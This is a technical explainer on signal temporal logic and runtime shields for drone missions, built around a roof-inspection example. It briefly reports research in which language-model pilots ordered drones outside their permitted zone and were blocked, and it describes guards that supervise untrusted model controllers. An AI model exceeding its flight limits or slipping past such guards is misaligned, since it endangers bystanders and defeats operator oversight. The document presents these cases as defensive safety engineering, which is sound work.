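# Temporal-logic rules and runtime shields for drone missions

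## Mission rules that geofences and altitude limits cannot express

Temporal-logic rules and runtime shields are used to keep an autonomous drone within limits on its conduct as well as its location. These limits can cover how near it may come to people, how long it may stay in one spot, and what must happen before it goes somewhere. A temporal-logic rule states such a limit in a formal language, precisely enough for a program to decide whether a flight obeys it. A runtime shield, which engineers compute from the rule, checks the drone's actions during the flight and replaces any that would make a violation unavoidable.

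A drone's autopilot, the onboard software that keeps it stable and flies it to commanded points, usually enforces a geofence (a virtual boundary on the map) and an altitude ceiling. These limits work well even when the commander is unreliable. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) let language models fly simulated and real drones by calling functions such as "take off". They designed the system on the premise that the model should not be trusted, because the same request can produce different commands on different occasions and an attacker can plant instructions in the model's input. In 62 of the simulated trials, a model ordered the drone out of its permitted zone, and the server between the model and the aircraft blocked the order every time. But most of what a householder would ask of a drone has little to do with the boundary.

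### What a geofence and a ceiling check

PX4 and ArduPilot are the two dominant open-source autopilots, and their fences work in much the same way. PX4's *Geofence* page describes two forms: a plain cylinder around the home position, and a plan made of polygons and circles, each either an inclusion area (fly inside it) or an exclusion area (stay out). The test itself is short. Cyr and Gubler (2013), in *geofence.h*, a file of PX4's source code, set it out in a comment. With $p$ for the drone's horizontal position, $h$ for its altitude, $I_1,\dots,I_m$ for the inclusion areas and $E_1,\dots,E_n$ for the exclusion areas, the drone passes if

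$$(p \in I_1 \lor \dots \lor p \in I_m) \;\land\; p \notin E_1 \land \dots \land p \notin E_n \;\land\; h_{\min} \le h \le h_{\max}.$$

ArduPilot's *Fences* page describes altitude limits that apply everywhere and, by default, are measured from the home position, so a 30 m ceiling does not keep the drone away from someone standing on a roof. The status message ArduPilot sends to the ground contains a 0 when the drone is inside the fence and a 1 when it is outside.

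A geofence or altitude limit checks only the drone's position, not the time, other objects or earlier events. It produces the same result every time the drone returns to a position, so it cannot express a rule that allows the drone to be there on one occasion and forbids it on another.

The basic fence also triggers a response (hover, return, land and so on) only after the drone has crossed it, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* page. The development version of PX4 therefore adds a "contingency" boundary inside the main one, with a margin of at least the stopping distance $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is the top speed and $a$ is the braking acceleration. For a drone that flies at 10 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s², the minimum margin is about 17 m. This gives the drone room to stop, but the fence still checks only its position.

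The same two limits appear in software written for language-model pilots. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a drone agent whose safety layer checks every motion command against an altitude band and a horizontal fence around the takeoff point. The layer adjusts an out-of-range altitude to fit the band and aborts any command that would cross the fence. The paper acknowledges that the agent is brittle when the scene changes mid-mission, because it doesn't revise its plan for a new obstacle until a command fails.

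### A roof inspection with four rules

Take a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that inspects the roof of a house after a storm. A language-model planner reads the owner's requests in ordinary English and turns them into flight commands. The geofence follows the property line and the ceiling is 30 m. Four further rules apply:

- P (people): stay at least 10 m from any person.
- L (lingering): never stay within 15 m of a given window, here a neighbour's bedroom window, for more than 30 s at a stretch.
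- A (access): do not enter the yard before the resident gives permission.
- T (time): finish within 5 minutes.

A command to fly to the north gutter at a height of 6 m satisfies the geofence and the altitude limit, and is harmless until a roofer sets up a ladder there. Rule P forbids the drone from coming within 10 m of any person, so the forbidden area moves as people do. A permanent exclusion circle around the ladder would block the inspection even when nobody is there, and would not protect the roofer after they walked round the corner. Uploading a new fence every second to follow the roofer would fail if they walked within 10 m of the drone, because PX4 rejects any new fence that a flying drone would immediately breach.

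Ordinary obstacle avoidance does not enforce such rules either. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, point out that a planner using geometry alone gives a person and a lamp post the same clearance. They added category-dependent margins and a short memory for people who pass behind something, then compared 20 simulated flights with these additions to 20 without them. Collision events fell from 1.35 to 0.45 per flight, but paths lengthened from 54.5 m to 68.7 m. The average worst-case clearance was still only about half a metre, and its improvement was not statistically significant. The modified planner favours larger clearances but does not enforce a minimum such as 10 m.

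Rule L limits how long the drone may stay within 15 m of a bedroom window. "Hover here and photograph the chimney for a minute" is a reasonable inspection command, but 9 m from the window it also looks like spying. An exclusion circle would block even the quick pass that the inspection needs, while removing the circle would let the drone hover there indefinitely.

The evidence is against leaving timing to the planner, at least for planners of the kind Ramos Silva and Burke tested. When they asked models to hold position for about ten seconds, the holds ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 s, and only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of the target. A model in their system has no clock and can let time pass only by making another function call. They conclude that anything with a deadline belongs in code beneath the model.

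Rule A is difficult to express because it depends on the order of events. If the resident gives permission at 14:04, descending into the yard is wrong at 14:03 and fine at 14:05, at the same coordinates. An operator could mark the yard as an exclusion area and lift it by hand when permission arrives, and ArduPilot lets a ground station switch fences on and off in flight. But the operator would then be the one applying rule A, because the fence only enforces its current setting.

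Rule T is a partial exception. PX4 has an optional maximum flight time, off by default, after which the drone turns for home. This setting limits time rather than airspace, and it comes close to expressing the rule. But if it is set to 300 s, the drone only begins its return at the fifth minute, so the operator has to work out how long the trip home takes and subtract that from the 300 s.

The rules can also conflict. Suppose the roofer walks towards the hovering drone, and the only clear way out is over the yard, which the drone does not yet have permission to cross. The drone must then break either rule P or rule A. When several alarms occur at once, PX4 takes the most severe action, so "land" overrides "return". This policy ranks the responses but does not determine which rule matters more, and in this case the more severe response could land the drone right next to the roofer.

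### From an instruction to an intervention

Suppose the owner types: "Get a close look at the chimney, and don't hang about by the neighbour's window." The planner schedules a 60 s hover 9 m from the window. Several steps must happen before the hover can be stopped.

A person or program must first turn the second half of the sentence into a *specification*, which is one or more rules written in a formal language so that a program can decide whether a flight obeys them. Rule L, in careful English, is that at every moment of the flight, the drone is more than 15 m from the window at some point in the following 30 s. A *signal* is a quantity that varies over time, here the distance from the drone to the window. The onboard software computes this distance from its estimate of the drone's position, so it is only as accurate as that estimate. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no test on signals at one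 moment, here "the distance is more than 15 m".

A *monitor* is a program that reads the signals in flight and reports whether the specification holds, is violated or is still undecided. When the drone crosses inside the 15 m line, the 30 s limit starts and the monitor reports that visit as "undecided". If the drone is still inside the line when the 30 s end, the report changes to "violated".

By then it is too late to intervene. From a hover 9 m away, the drone has 6 m to cover. If it flies straight out, accelerating at 2 m/s² to a top speed of 2 m/s, that takes 3.5 s, so the intervention has to start by about second 26. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) give the general version of this problem in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Two aircraft must stay 30 m apart, and one is still just outside that distance but closing too fast for its pilot to avoid breaking the limit.

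A complete chain of this sort exists for a ground robot. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) start from plain-language rules such as "do not harm humans". A language model that never sees the user's messages combines these rules with the robot's current map and writes temporal-logic formulas about specific places and actions. A conventional algorithm then checks the plan proposed by a second language model. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the robot carries it out; if not, the algorithm substitutes one that does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the second model proposed, but they acknowledge that the formulas may not capture what the designer meant by harm.

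### Planning under a rule and guarding against a planner

A specification can go in one of two places. One is inside the planner. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) surveys methods that generate a robot's path or controller directly from a formula, typically with a proof that the result satisfies it. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes a drone version. A program translates the user's instruction into a formula, and a constrained planner searches for a trajectory that obeys it, relaxing some of the task's goals if none exists. In the roof example, a planner like this would photograph the chimney in two short visits.

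The other place for the rules is a guard around somebody else's planner. In the general design, called *runtime assurance*, a trusted component supervises an untrusted controller and intervenes when safety is at risk. The controller can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues open with an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, until an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system worked without a model of the pilot's intentions. For the same reason, engineers do not have to verify a guard again each time the controller changes, which is an advantage when the controller is a language model with a new version every few months.

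A guard can take only a few actions. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, De Niza, Andersson and Moreno put one on a small indoor drone that a user flew with a game controller. The guard let a movement command through if it kept the drone inside the fence, and otherwise substituted a safe command, such as hovering. A second component ordered a hover whenever the check took too long, which happened often enough in testing to matter.

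Hovering is a sensible fallback for a geofence, since a stationary drone does not cross the boundary, but it can be the wrong response for the four roof rules. Hovering beside the window violates rule L, a person can walk up to a hovering drone, and hovering uses up the five minutes. Refusing commands, which is mostly what Ramos Silva and Burke's server does, has the same weakness because it leaves the drone where it was. A guard for these rules needs a backup controller that can also retreat or land, and it has to act while retreating still works.

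An engineer can use both. A planner that follows the rules will seldom trigger the guard, and the guard covers the planner's errors.

### Where the ideas came from

The formal languages for such rules began with software. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed verifying programs, especially concurrent ones, by reasoning about when events happen relative to one another, and adapted a tense logic to do so. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of that work, can express order over discrete steps ("not this until that"), which is enough for rule A. It cannot directly express measured times or quantities, such as 30 s or 10 m.

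*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced what became signal temporal logic (STL), whose predicates test real-valued signals and whose operators carry time limits. A later paper by Maler and Nickovic gives a circuit example in which, whenever a trigger rises, a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. Rule L has much the same structure, with a window in place of the trigger.

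The guard has a separate origin in control engineering, where Sha, Seto and colleagues developed the simplex architecture in the 1990s. As de Niza and colleagues summarise it, a monitor switches from a capable but untrusted controller to a simple trusted one when the system is in danger of becoming unstable.

Ways to express priority between rules came last, from work on self-driving cars, where traffic law, safety and local custom regularly conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), written at the car company nuTonomy, describes a rulebook that scores how badly an outcome violates each rule. The rulebook also orders the rules by importance, though it may leave some pairs unranked. No outcome counts as infeasible, so if every option is bad, the vehicle takes the least bad one. If rule P ranked above rule A,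 the drone with the roofer walking towards it would cross the yard without permission.

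## Writing drone rules in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic can express each of the four roof rules in about a line. The notation consists of predicates, the connectives "not", "and" and "or", and three operators for time.

### Predicates and operators

An STL predicate has the form $g(x(t)) \ge 0$, where $x(t)$ is the values of the signals at time $t$ and the function $g$ maps them to one number. For "at least 10 m from the nearest person", $g = d_P - 10$, where $d_P$ is the distance to that person in metres. The value of $g$ is positive when the drone is more than 10 m away, zero at exactly 10 m and negative when it is closer.

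A short grammar covers everything else. In it, $\mu$ stands for any predicate and $\varphi$ for any formula, and the vertical bars separate the permitted forms:

$$\varphi ::= \mu \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \land \varphi_2 \mid \varphi_1 \lor \varphi_2 \mid G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi \mid F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi \mid \varphi_1\, U_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2$$

The symbols $\neg$, $\land$ and $\lor$ are "not", "and" and "or". With times in seconds, the other three read aloud as follows:

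- $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$: "always, from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now, $\varphi$" (G for "globally").
- $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$: "eventually, at some moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now, $\varphi$" (F for "future").
- $\varphi_1\, U_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2$: "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$, and $\varphi_2$ comes true between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now".

"From now" needs some care. For a complete specification, "now" is usually takeoff, but an operator inside another operator starts its count afresh at every moment the outer one covers. The order of nesting therefore changes the meaning. Marchesini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based Planning Under STL Specifications*, give a drone task with both orders. For the next ten minutes the drone must get back to its charger at least every two minutes, and at some point it must visit a site and stay for a minute. With times in minutes, the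 formula is

$$G_{[0,10]}F_{[0,2]}\,(\text{at charger}) \;\land\; F_{[0,10]}G_{[0,1]}\,(\text{at site}).$$

"Always eventually" means the drone keeps returning to a place, and "eventually always" means it arrives and stays. The upper time limits of nested operators add up. At minute 10, the charger rule still allows two minutes for the next visit, so a program may need twelve minutes of flight data to check a ten-minute task.

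Linear temporal logic (LTL) has no time limits or quantities and works only with true-or-false statements. Schirmer (2025) points out in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that once a program has reduced a series of altitude readings to "varies by at most five metres: true", the readings and the threshold are gone. STL keeps the numbers, but Tumova and colleagues note that verifying a system against a formula, or generating a controller from one, is generally decidable for LTL and undecidable for STL (no algorithm can settle every case).

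### Satisfaction and robustness

A formula can be evaluated on a flight for satisfaction, which is yes or no, or for robustness, written $\rho$, which is a number. The sign of $\rho$ shows whether the flight satisfies the formula, and its size shows by what margin. A program computes both satisfaction and robustness by starting with the predicates and working outward to the full formula.

| Formula | The flight satisfies it at time $t$ if | Robustness at time $t$ |
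|---|---|---|
| $g(x) \ge 0$ | $g(x(t)) \ge 0$ | $g(x(t))$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | $\varphi$ fails at $t$ | $-\rho_{\varphi}(t)$ |
| $\varphi_1 \land \varphi_2$ | both hold at $t$ | $\min(\rho_{\varphi_1}(t),\, \rho_{\varphi_2}(t))$ |
| $\varphi_1 \lor \varphi_2$ | at least one holds at $t$ | $\max(\rho_{\varphi_1}(t),\, \rho_{\varphi_2}(t))$ |
| $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | $\min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho_{\varphi}(t')$ |
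| $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | $\max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho_{\varphi}(t')$ |
| $\varphi_1\, U_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2$ | $\varphi_2$ holds at some $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$, and $\varphi_1$ holds from $t$ to $t'$ | $\max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\big(\rho_{\varphi_2}(t'),\, \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t']} \rho_{\varphi_1}(t'')\big)$ |

"And" takes the minimum because two requirements together have only as much margin as the tighter one. "Always" is an "and" over every moment in the interval, so it takes the minimum too. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum, since one good option or one good moment is enough. For "until", the program finds the smallest margin up to each moment at which $\varphi_2$ might come true, then keeps the largest of these.

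Authors disagree about whether a robustness of exactly zero satisfies a rule. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* counts it as satisfied. Silano, Afifi and colleagues (2026) count it as a violation in *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration*, where they plan flights for a drone that hands tools to a worker on a power line. If the minimum distance from a person is 10 m, a drone at exactly 10 m passes under the first convention but not the second. The difference hardly matters in flight, but it can cause two programs to evaluate the same flight log differently.

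### The four roof rules as formulas

Let time 0 be takeoff, and let $H$ be the length of the flight record in seconds. Rule P (stay at least 10 m from any person) becomes

$$G_{[0,H]}\,(d_P - 10 \ge 0).$$

Suppose a log records distances of 14, 12, 9 and 11 m to the nearest person. Subtracting the required 10 m gives margins of 4, 2, −1 and 1 m. The "always" operator takes the smallest margin, so the robustness is −1 m. The flight violated the rule by 1 m at the closest distance in the log.

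Rule L (never stay within 15 m of the neighbour's window for more than 30 s) uses the same "always eventually" pattern as the charger task. With $d_W$ for the distance to the window,

$$G_{[0,H-30]}\,F_{[0,30]}\,(d_W - 15 > 0).$$

In words: always, within the next 30 s, the distance exceeds 15 m. It may not be obvious that this forbids lingering. Suppose the drone comes within 15 m at second 100 and stays there until second 140. At second 100, the "eventually" part requires a moment beyond 15 m at some point up to second 130. There is none, so "eventually" fails at second 100, and a single failure is enough to make "always" fail. If the drone leaves at second 120 instead, every moment of the visit has an exit at most 20 s ahead, and the formula holds. The outer operator stops 30 s before the end of the record because each check needs the 30 s that follow it. (The drone can also start a fresh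 30 s by slipping outside the line for an instant, a loophole that the next section takes up.)

Here is the calculation for a one-minute record with a reading every 10 s:

| Time (s) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to window (m) | 20 | 13 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 22 | 25 |
| Distance minus 15 | 5 | −2 | −6 | −4 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Largest margin in the next 30 s | 5 | 1 | 7 | 10 | | | |

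The bottom row is the "eventually" part, which takes a maximum. "Always" then takes the minimum of that row, so the robustness is 1, and on these readings the flight satisfies rule L with a metre to spare. The 60 s hover that the planner scheduled 9 m from the window contains a full 30 s in which every margin is −6, so its robustness is −6. To satisfy the rule, the drone needed to be more than 6 m further out at some point in that stretch.

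Rule A (do not enter the yard before the resident gives permission) needs "until". Let $d_Y$ be the distance to the edge of the yard, positive outside and negative inside, and let $q$ be a signal that jumps from −1 to 1 when the resident gives permission. A natural first attempt is

$$(d_Y > 0)\; U_{[0,H]}\; (q > 0),$$

or "not in the yard until permission". Schirmer uses the same pattern to make a drone visit waypoints in order: not at B until at A. It suits waypoints because reaching A is part of the mission. Permission is different. "Until" requires its second half to come true at some point, so if the resident never answers, a drone that keeps out of the yard for the whole flight still violates the formula. Nobody means that by rule A. The repair is to accept a flight that never enters:

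$$\big[(d_Y > 0)\; U_{[0,H]}\; (q > 0)\big] \;\lor\; G_{[0,H]}\,(d_Y > 0).$$

Even this version places no condition on what happens after permission is given. If the resident can withdraw permission, so that $q$ drops back to −1, a better formula is $G_{[0,H]}\big((d_Y > 0) \lor (q > 0)\big)$, which requires that at every moment the drone is outside the yard or currently has permission to be in it.

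Rule T (finish within 5 minutes) looks like the easiest of the four. But "eventually, within 300 s, the drone is on the ground" is true at time 0, before it has taken off. The formula needs a signal for the finished job, say $m$, which jumps from −1 to 1 when the drone has landed after the inspection:

$$F_{[0,300]}\,(m > 0).$$

An engineer can join all four formulas with "and" to get a single specification, whose robustness is the minimum of the four.

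### A real rule with a condition

Rule P has one fixed distance, but the distances in aviation law often depend on how the drone is flying. An example is subcategory A2 of the European Union's "open" category for lower-risk flights. A2 allows drones with a class C2 label to fly in towns if they keep away from "uninvolved" people.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, publishes the regulation with its own guidance on the page *UAS.OPEN.010 General provisions*. Under point UAS.OPEN.030, the drone must not fly over uninvolved people and must stay at least 30 m from them horizontally. The pilot may reduce this to as little as 5 m if the drone's low-speed mode is active and the pilot has first evaluated the weather, the drone's performance and the segregation of the area below. The guidance refers to a low-speed mode set to 3 m/s. It also specifies that the distance is measured from the spot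 where the drone would land if it fell straight down.

Let $d_U$ be that horizontal distance to the nearest uninvolved person. Let $s$ be 1 when low-speed mode is on and −1 when it is off, and let $e$ be 1 once the pilot has made the evaluation and −1 before. Then the distance rule is

$$G_{[0,H]}\Big[(d_U \ge 30) \;\lor\; \big((s > 0) \land (e > 0) \land (d_U \ge 5)\big)\Big].$$

The ban on flying over people needs no separate clause, because a drone directly above someone is at a horizontal distance of zero. No sensor can supply the signal $e$, so the pilot has to enter it by pressing a button or ticking a box. The formula can check only that the pilot did so, not how carefully the pilot did the evaluation.

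The formula depends on which text the engineer works from. EASA's plain-language answer to the question *What are the requirements under the subcategories of the 'open' category?*, last updated in November 2023, gives the simpler rule of keeping a distance equal to the drone's height and never less than 5 m. Formalising only that rule gives $G_{[0,H]}\big((d_U \ge h) \land (d_U \ge 5)\big)$, where $h$ is the height. This formula accepts a drone flying at full speed 12 m up and 12 m from a bystander, although the regulation requires 30 m. The height rule also appears in the guidance as a reference for pilots flying close to people, and an engineer could add it as a further condition. It would then be the stricter of the two conditions for any drone above 30 m.

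Rule P does not guarantee compliance with A2 either. A roof drone 12 m from a passer-by in its normal flight mode satisfies rule P but breaks the EU rule. EASA also does not allow autonomous drones in the open category, which affects drones that language models fly. It defines autonomous drones as those that can fly safely without a pilot's intervention, with the help of artificial intelligence. The A2 formula therefore suits a drone with a responsible pilot, as a check on what the pilot or the pilot's software does.

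### Weaknesses of robustness

For an "always" rule, robustness depends only on the worst moment. The log with distances of 14, 12, 9 and 11 m scores −1 on rule P, and so does a log with 9, 9, 9 and 9 m, even though the drone was too close only briefly in the first and throughout the second. Specialists call this *locality*. A related problem, *masking*, occurs when one part of an "and" or "or" determines the result, so the margins of the other parts don't affect it.

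Both cause difficulty for a planner that improves a trajectory by small adjustments, because improving any moment other than the worst leaves the score unchanged. Silano and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, $-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_i e^{-\lambda\rho_i}$, which every margin affects. For margins of 4, 2, −1 and 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the approximation gives −1.18, compared with a true minimum of −1, and the error shrinks as $\lambda$ grows.

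*Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) uses a different average that always has the correct sign. For "and" and "always", if every margin is positive, the score is their geometric mean, apart from a small smoothing constant. If any margin is negative, the program sets the positive ones to zero, takes the root mean square of the full set and puts a minus sign in front, again apart from the smoothing constant. The log with one bad reading now scores −0.5 and the log with four scores −1. But −0.5 is not the distance by which the drone missed the limit at any moment. A planner can use the score to search for a better flight, but the ordinary minimum is more useful to a householder who wants to know how close the drone came.

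Robustness also mixes units. Suppose a drone flies 12 m from a bystander with low-speed mode off, after the pilot has made the evaluation. The 30 m branch of the A2 formula has a margin of −18. The 5 m branch has margins of −1 (mode off), 1 (evaluation made) and 7 (distance), so its minimum is −1. "Or" takes the larger of −18 and −1, so the robustness is −1. That value is just the number that stands for "off", so it doesn't show that the flight was a near miss. If the engineer had used −100 and 100 for the two on-off signals, the same flight would have scored −18.

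Combining metres and seconds causes the same problem. If an engineer writes rule T with a flight timer, its margin is the number of seconds left when the drone lands. A flight that kept 2 m clear of the limit in rule P and landed 20 s early then has a combined robustness of 2, so rule P looks tighter. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 2/10 = 0.2 for distance and 20/300 ≈ 0.07 for time, which makes rule T tighter. Scaling never changes the sign, so it doesn't affect whether the flight passes. But the size of the robustness depends on how many seconds are treated as equal to a metre, and someone has to decide that deliberately.

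Uzun and Açıkmeşe's drone example has the same feature. A simulated quadrotor must stay below 5 m/s until it reaches a charging station of radius 0.2 m. Their speed margin is $25 - v^2$, in m²/s², and their station margin is $0.04$ minus the squared distance to the station's centre, in m². Under the standard definition, the robustness of this "until" formula cannot exceed 0.04, however slowly the drone flies.

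Standard robustness is also a poor measure of timing. Suppose the resident gives permission at 14:04, when the drone is at least a metre outside the yard. Rule A then has a robustness of 1 whether the drone enters one second or 15 minutes later, because the on-off signal $q$ caps the result. Tumova and colleagues mention a separate measure, temporal robustness, which is how far a flight can be delayed or advanced before the verdict changes. Entering one second after permission has a temporal robustness of about one second.

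### Violations between samples

The definitions above cover every moment of a flight, but a computer usually has readings only at intervals. Suppose a drone flies past a roofer in a straight line at 10 m/s, and its closest distance is 9 m. If it logs the distance once a second, the two readings on either side of the closest point can both be $\sqrt{9^2 + 5^2} \approx 10.3$ m. The robustness of rule P computed from the log is then about 0.3, but the true value is −1.

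The worked example for rule L has the same flaw. If the distance changed steadily between readings, the drone crossed the 15 m line at 7.1 s and came back out at 38 s, a stay of almost 31 s. The true robustness is then −0.25, but the calculation from the readings gave 1. With "eventually", the error can go the other way. A drone may pass through a required spot between two readings, and a planner that checks only the readings will then reject a flight that satisfies the rule.

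The traditional remedy is a safety margin. If the drone and a person can approach each other at no more than $v$ metres per second, and the readings are $\Delta$ seconds apart, then the distance can dip at most $v\Delta/2$ below the smaller of two neighbouring readings. At 10 m/s with one reading a second, the dip can reach 5 m, so the program would have to enforce a distance of 15 m to guarantee 10 m. With 20 readings a second, the margin falls to 25 cm.

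A theorem in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) extends the idea to nested formulas such as rule L. If each predicate's value changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the signals, the change in the whole formula's robustness is bounded in the same way. For the distance predicates, the multiple is 1. So if a program reconstructs the flight between readings and its distances are always within 0.5 m of the true ones, a robustness of 0.6 for the reconstructed flight guarantees that the real flight satisfied the rule. However, margins also rule out flights that would have been fine, which is a real drawback in a small garden.

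Two papers from 2026 address the problem inside the planner. A trajectory planner of this type adjusts the drone's position, velocity and thrust at a few moments called nodes, and simulates the motion between them in smaller steps. Most earlier planners check the formula only at the nodes. Uzun and Açıkmeşe also check it at all the small steps, which adds little computation because the simulation has to compute those steps anyway. Their charging-station flight lasted 10.8 s and had five nodes, 2.7 s apart. With ten steps between neighbouring nodes, the planner checked the formula at 41 moments instead of five. It took about 16 ms on a laptop to find a flight that satisfied the formula at all of them.

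Uzun and Açıkmeşe call this "continuous-time" satisfaction, which slightly overstates it because the steps are still 0.27 s apart, and at 5 m/s the drone covers 1.3 m in that time. They themselves limit the guarantee to the accuracy of the numerical simulation. A planner that had to keep 10 m from a person would still need an extra margin, though a much smaller one than if it checked the rule only at the nodes.

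Their later paper, *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026), builds the rule into the drone's equations of motion. For an "always" rule, the basic idea is to add a variable that starts at zero and grows whenever the drone violates the rule. The planner then looks for a flight that ends with the variable at or very near zero. A brief dip below 10 m between two nodes increases the variable even though the rule holds at both nodes. Earlier work had done this only for "always". The paper extends it to "eventually" and "until", with a setting that trades accuracy against smoothness. The demonstrations include a simulated quadrotor whose specification combines "always", "eventually" and if-then conditions.

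Both methods apply to a planned trajectory, where a program can compute the drone's position at any moment. A monitor on a drone in flight has only its sensor readings, and nobody can plan the roofer's movements in advance, so the monitor still needs frequent readings and a margin for the gaps between them.

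## What signal temporal logic cannot say about a flight

Rule L limits each stay near the neighbour's window to 30 s, but a drone can obey it and still watch the window almost continuously. If the drone backs out past the 15 m line for one second in every 30, it still spends 580 s of every ten minutes inside the line. The neighbour probably wanted a limit closer to "at most 60 s in any 10 minutes", but STL has no operator that adds up time.

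Schirmer, who tests drone monitors at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), sorts the properties worth monitoring into four classes:

| Class | What it covers | Schirmer's example | A rule for the roof drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | order and timing of events | start a safe landing within 30 s of an emergency helicopter entering the airspace | no entry to the yard before permission |
| Statistical | averages, counts, totals | average altitude changes by at most 5 m from one second to the next | at most 60 s near the window in any 10 minutes |
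| Parameterized | one copy of a rule for each object that turns up | reach each new waypoint within its own time limit | do not follow the same person for more than 30 s |
| Spatial | relations between places | always have an emergency landing site within 1 km | always have a way out that is clear of people |

The four classes overlap, since an average or a count usually covers a period of time. STL suits the temporal class. Rules that compare several possible flights and rules about a drone's purpose fit none of the classes.

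### Accumulated time

An engineer can close the loophole within STL by requiring a long absence after each visit:

$$G_{[0,H-300]}\big[(d_W \le 15) \Rightarrow F_{[0,30]}\,G_{[0,270]}\,(d_W > 15)\big].$$

Under this formula, whenever the drone is within 15 m of the window, it must begin an absence of at least 270 s within the next 30 s. Any ten-minute period that includes parts of three visits must therefore also include two full absences, which leaves at most 60 s for the visits. But the formula is too strict, because three five-second passes, a minute apart, violate it even though they total only 15 s.

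The rule the neighbour wanted needs a sum. For every time $t$,

$$\int_t^{t+600} \mathbf{1}[d_W(s) \le 15]\,ds \;\le\; 60,$$

where the bracket is 1 while the drone is within 15 m and 0 otherwise. Whether STL can express this depends on whether time is continuous or comes in samples.

Suppose the drone records its distance once a second. A ten-minute window then holds 600 readings, and at least 540 of them must be above 15 m. An STL formula can list every acceptable set of 540 readings and join the sets with "or", but there are about $10^{83}$ of them. A cleverer method goes through the readings in order. Let $A_{i,k}$ mean "from reading $i$ to the end of the window, at most $k$ readings are inside the line". Then

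$$A_{i,k} = (\text{outside at } i \,\land\, A_{i+1,k}) \;\lor\; (\text{inside at } i \,\land\, A_{i+1,k-1}).$$

This takes roughly 35,000 named parts and is in effect a counting program in an awkward notation. *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (2015) cites a more general result, that counting operators let LTL express nothing new but make its formulas exponentially shorter. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) covers metric temporal logic (MTL), which has STL's time limits but only true-or-false statements. Counting adds no expressive power there either, if the flight has a bounded length and the formula is evaluated only on a list of timestamped events.

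Hirshfeld and Rabinovich (2007), in *Expressiveness of Metric modalities for continuous time*, proved that in continuous time a family of logics close to STL cannot express even "at least twice within the next time unit". Their proof uses a signal that is true only at isolated instants, 2/3 of a unit apart, like a flashing light. The statement "the light will flash at least twice within the next unit" is false for a third of a unit, then true for a third, and keeps alternating. Every formula in these logics eventually settles into one of four patterns, none of which matches this alternation: always true, always false, true exactly at the flashes, or true exactly between them.

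That proof assumes whole-number time limits. Hunter (2012), in *When is Metric Temporal Logic Expressively Complete?*, notes that MTL with fractional limits can express everything that first-order logic can, which is enough to count flashes. Total time is harder to express because a time limit compares the gap between two moments with a constant. If the drone makes two visits of $a$ and $b$ seconds with a break between them, the rule must compare $a+b$ with 60, and $a+b$ is generally not the gap between any two events in the flight.

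Computer scientists worked on this problem long before it came up in drone missions. *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (2010) describes Duration Calculus, a logic that measures the total time a system spends in a state. Its standard example is a gas burner that may leak for at most one-twentieth of any interval that lasts at least a minute.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add a single operator to STL. $C^{\tau}_{I}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds for at least $\tau$ time units in the interval $I$, not necessarily in one stretch. With one reading a second, the neighbour's limit becomes

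$$G_{[0,H-599]}\; C^{540}_{[0,599]}\,(d_W > 15).$$

The operator sets only a minimum, so the formula limits the time inside the line by requiring enough time outside it. The formula's robustness is the $\tau$-th largest margin in the interval. If three of five readings must be outside and the margins are 4, −2, 1, −6 and 3 m, the third largest is 1 m, so the flight passes by a metre. STL can express such a rule for sampled signals with the 35,000-part formula, though that formula would be impractical to write or check. Chen and colleagues work with sampled signals, so their claim that STL cannot express such rules at all is too strong.

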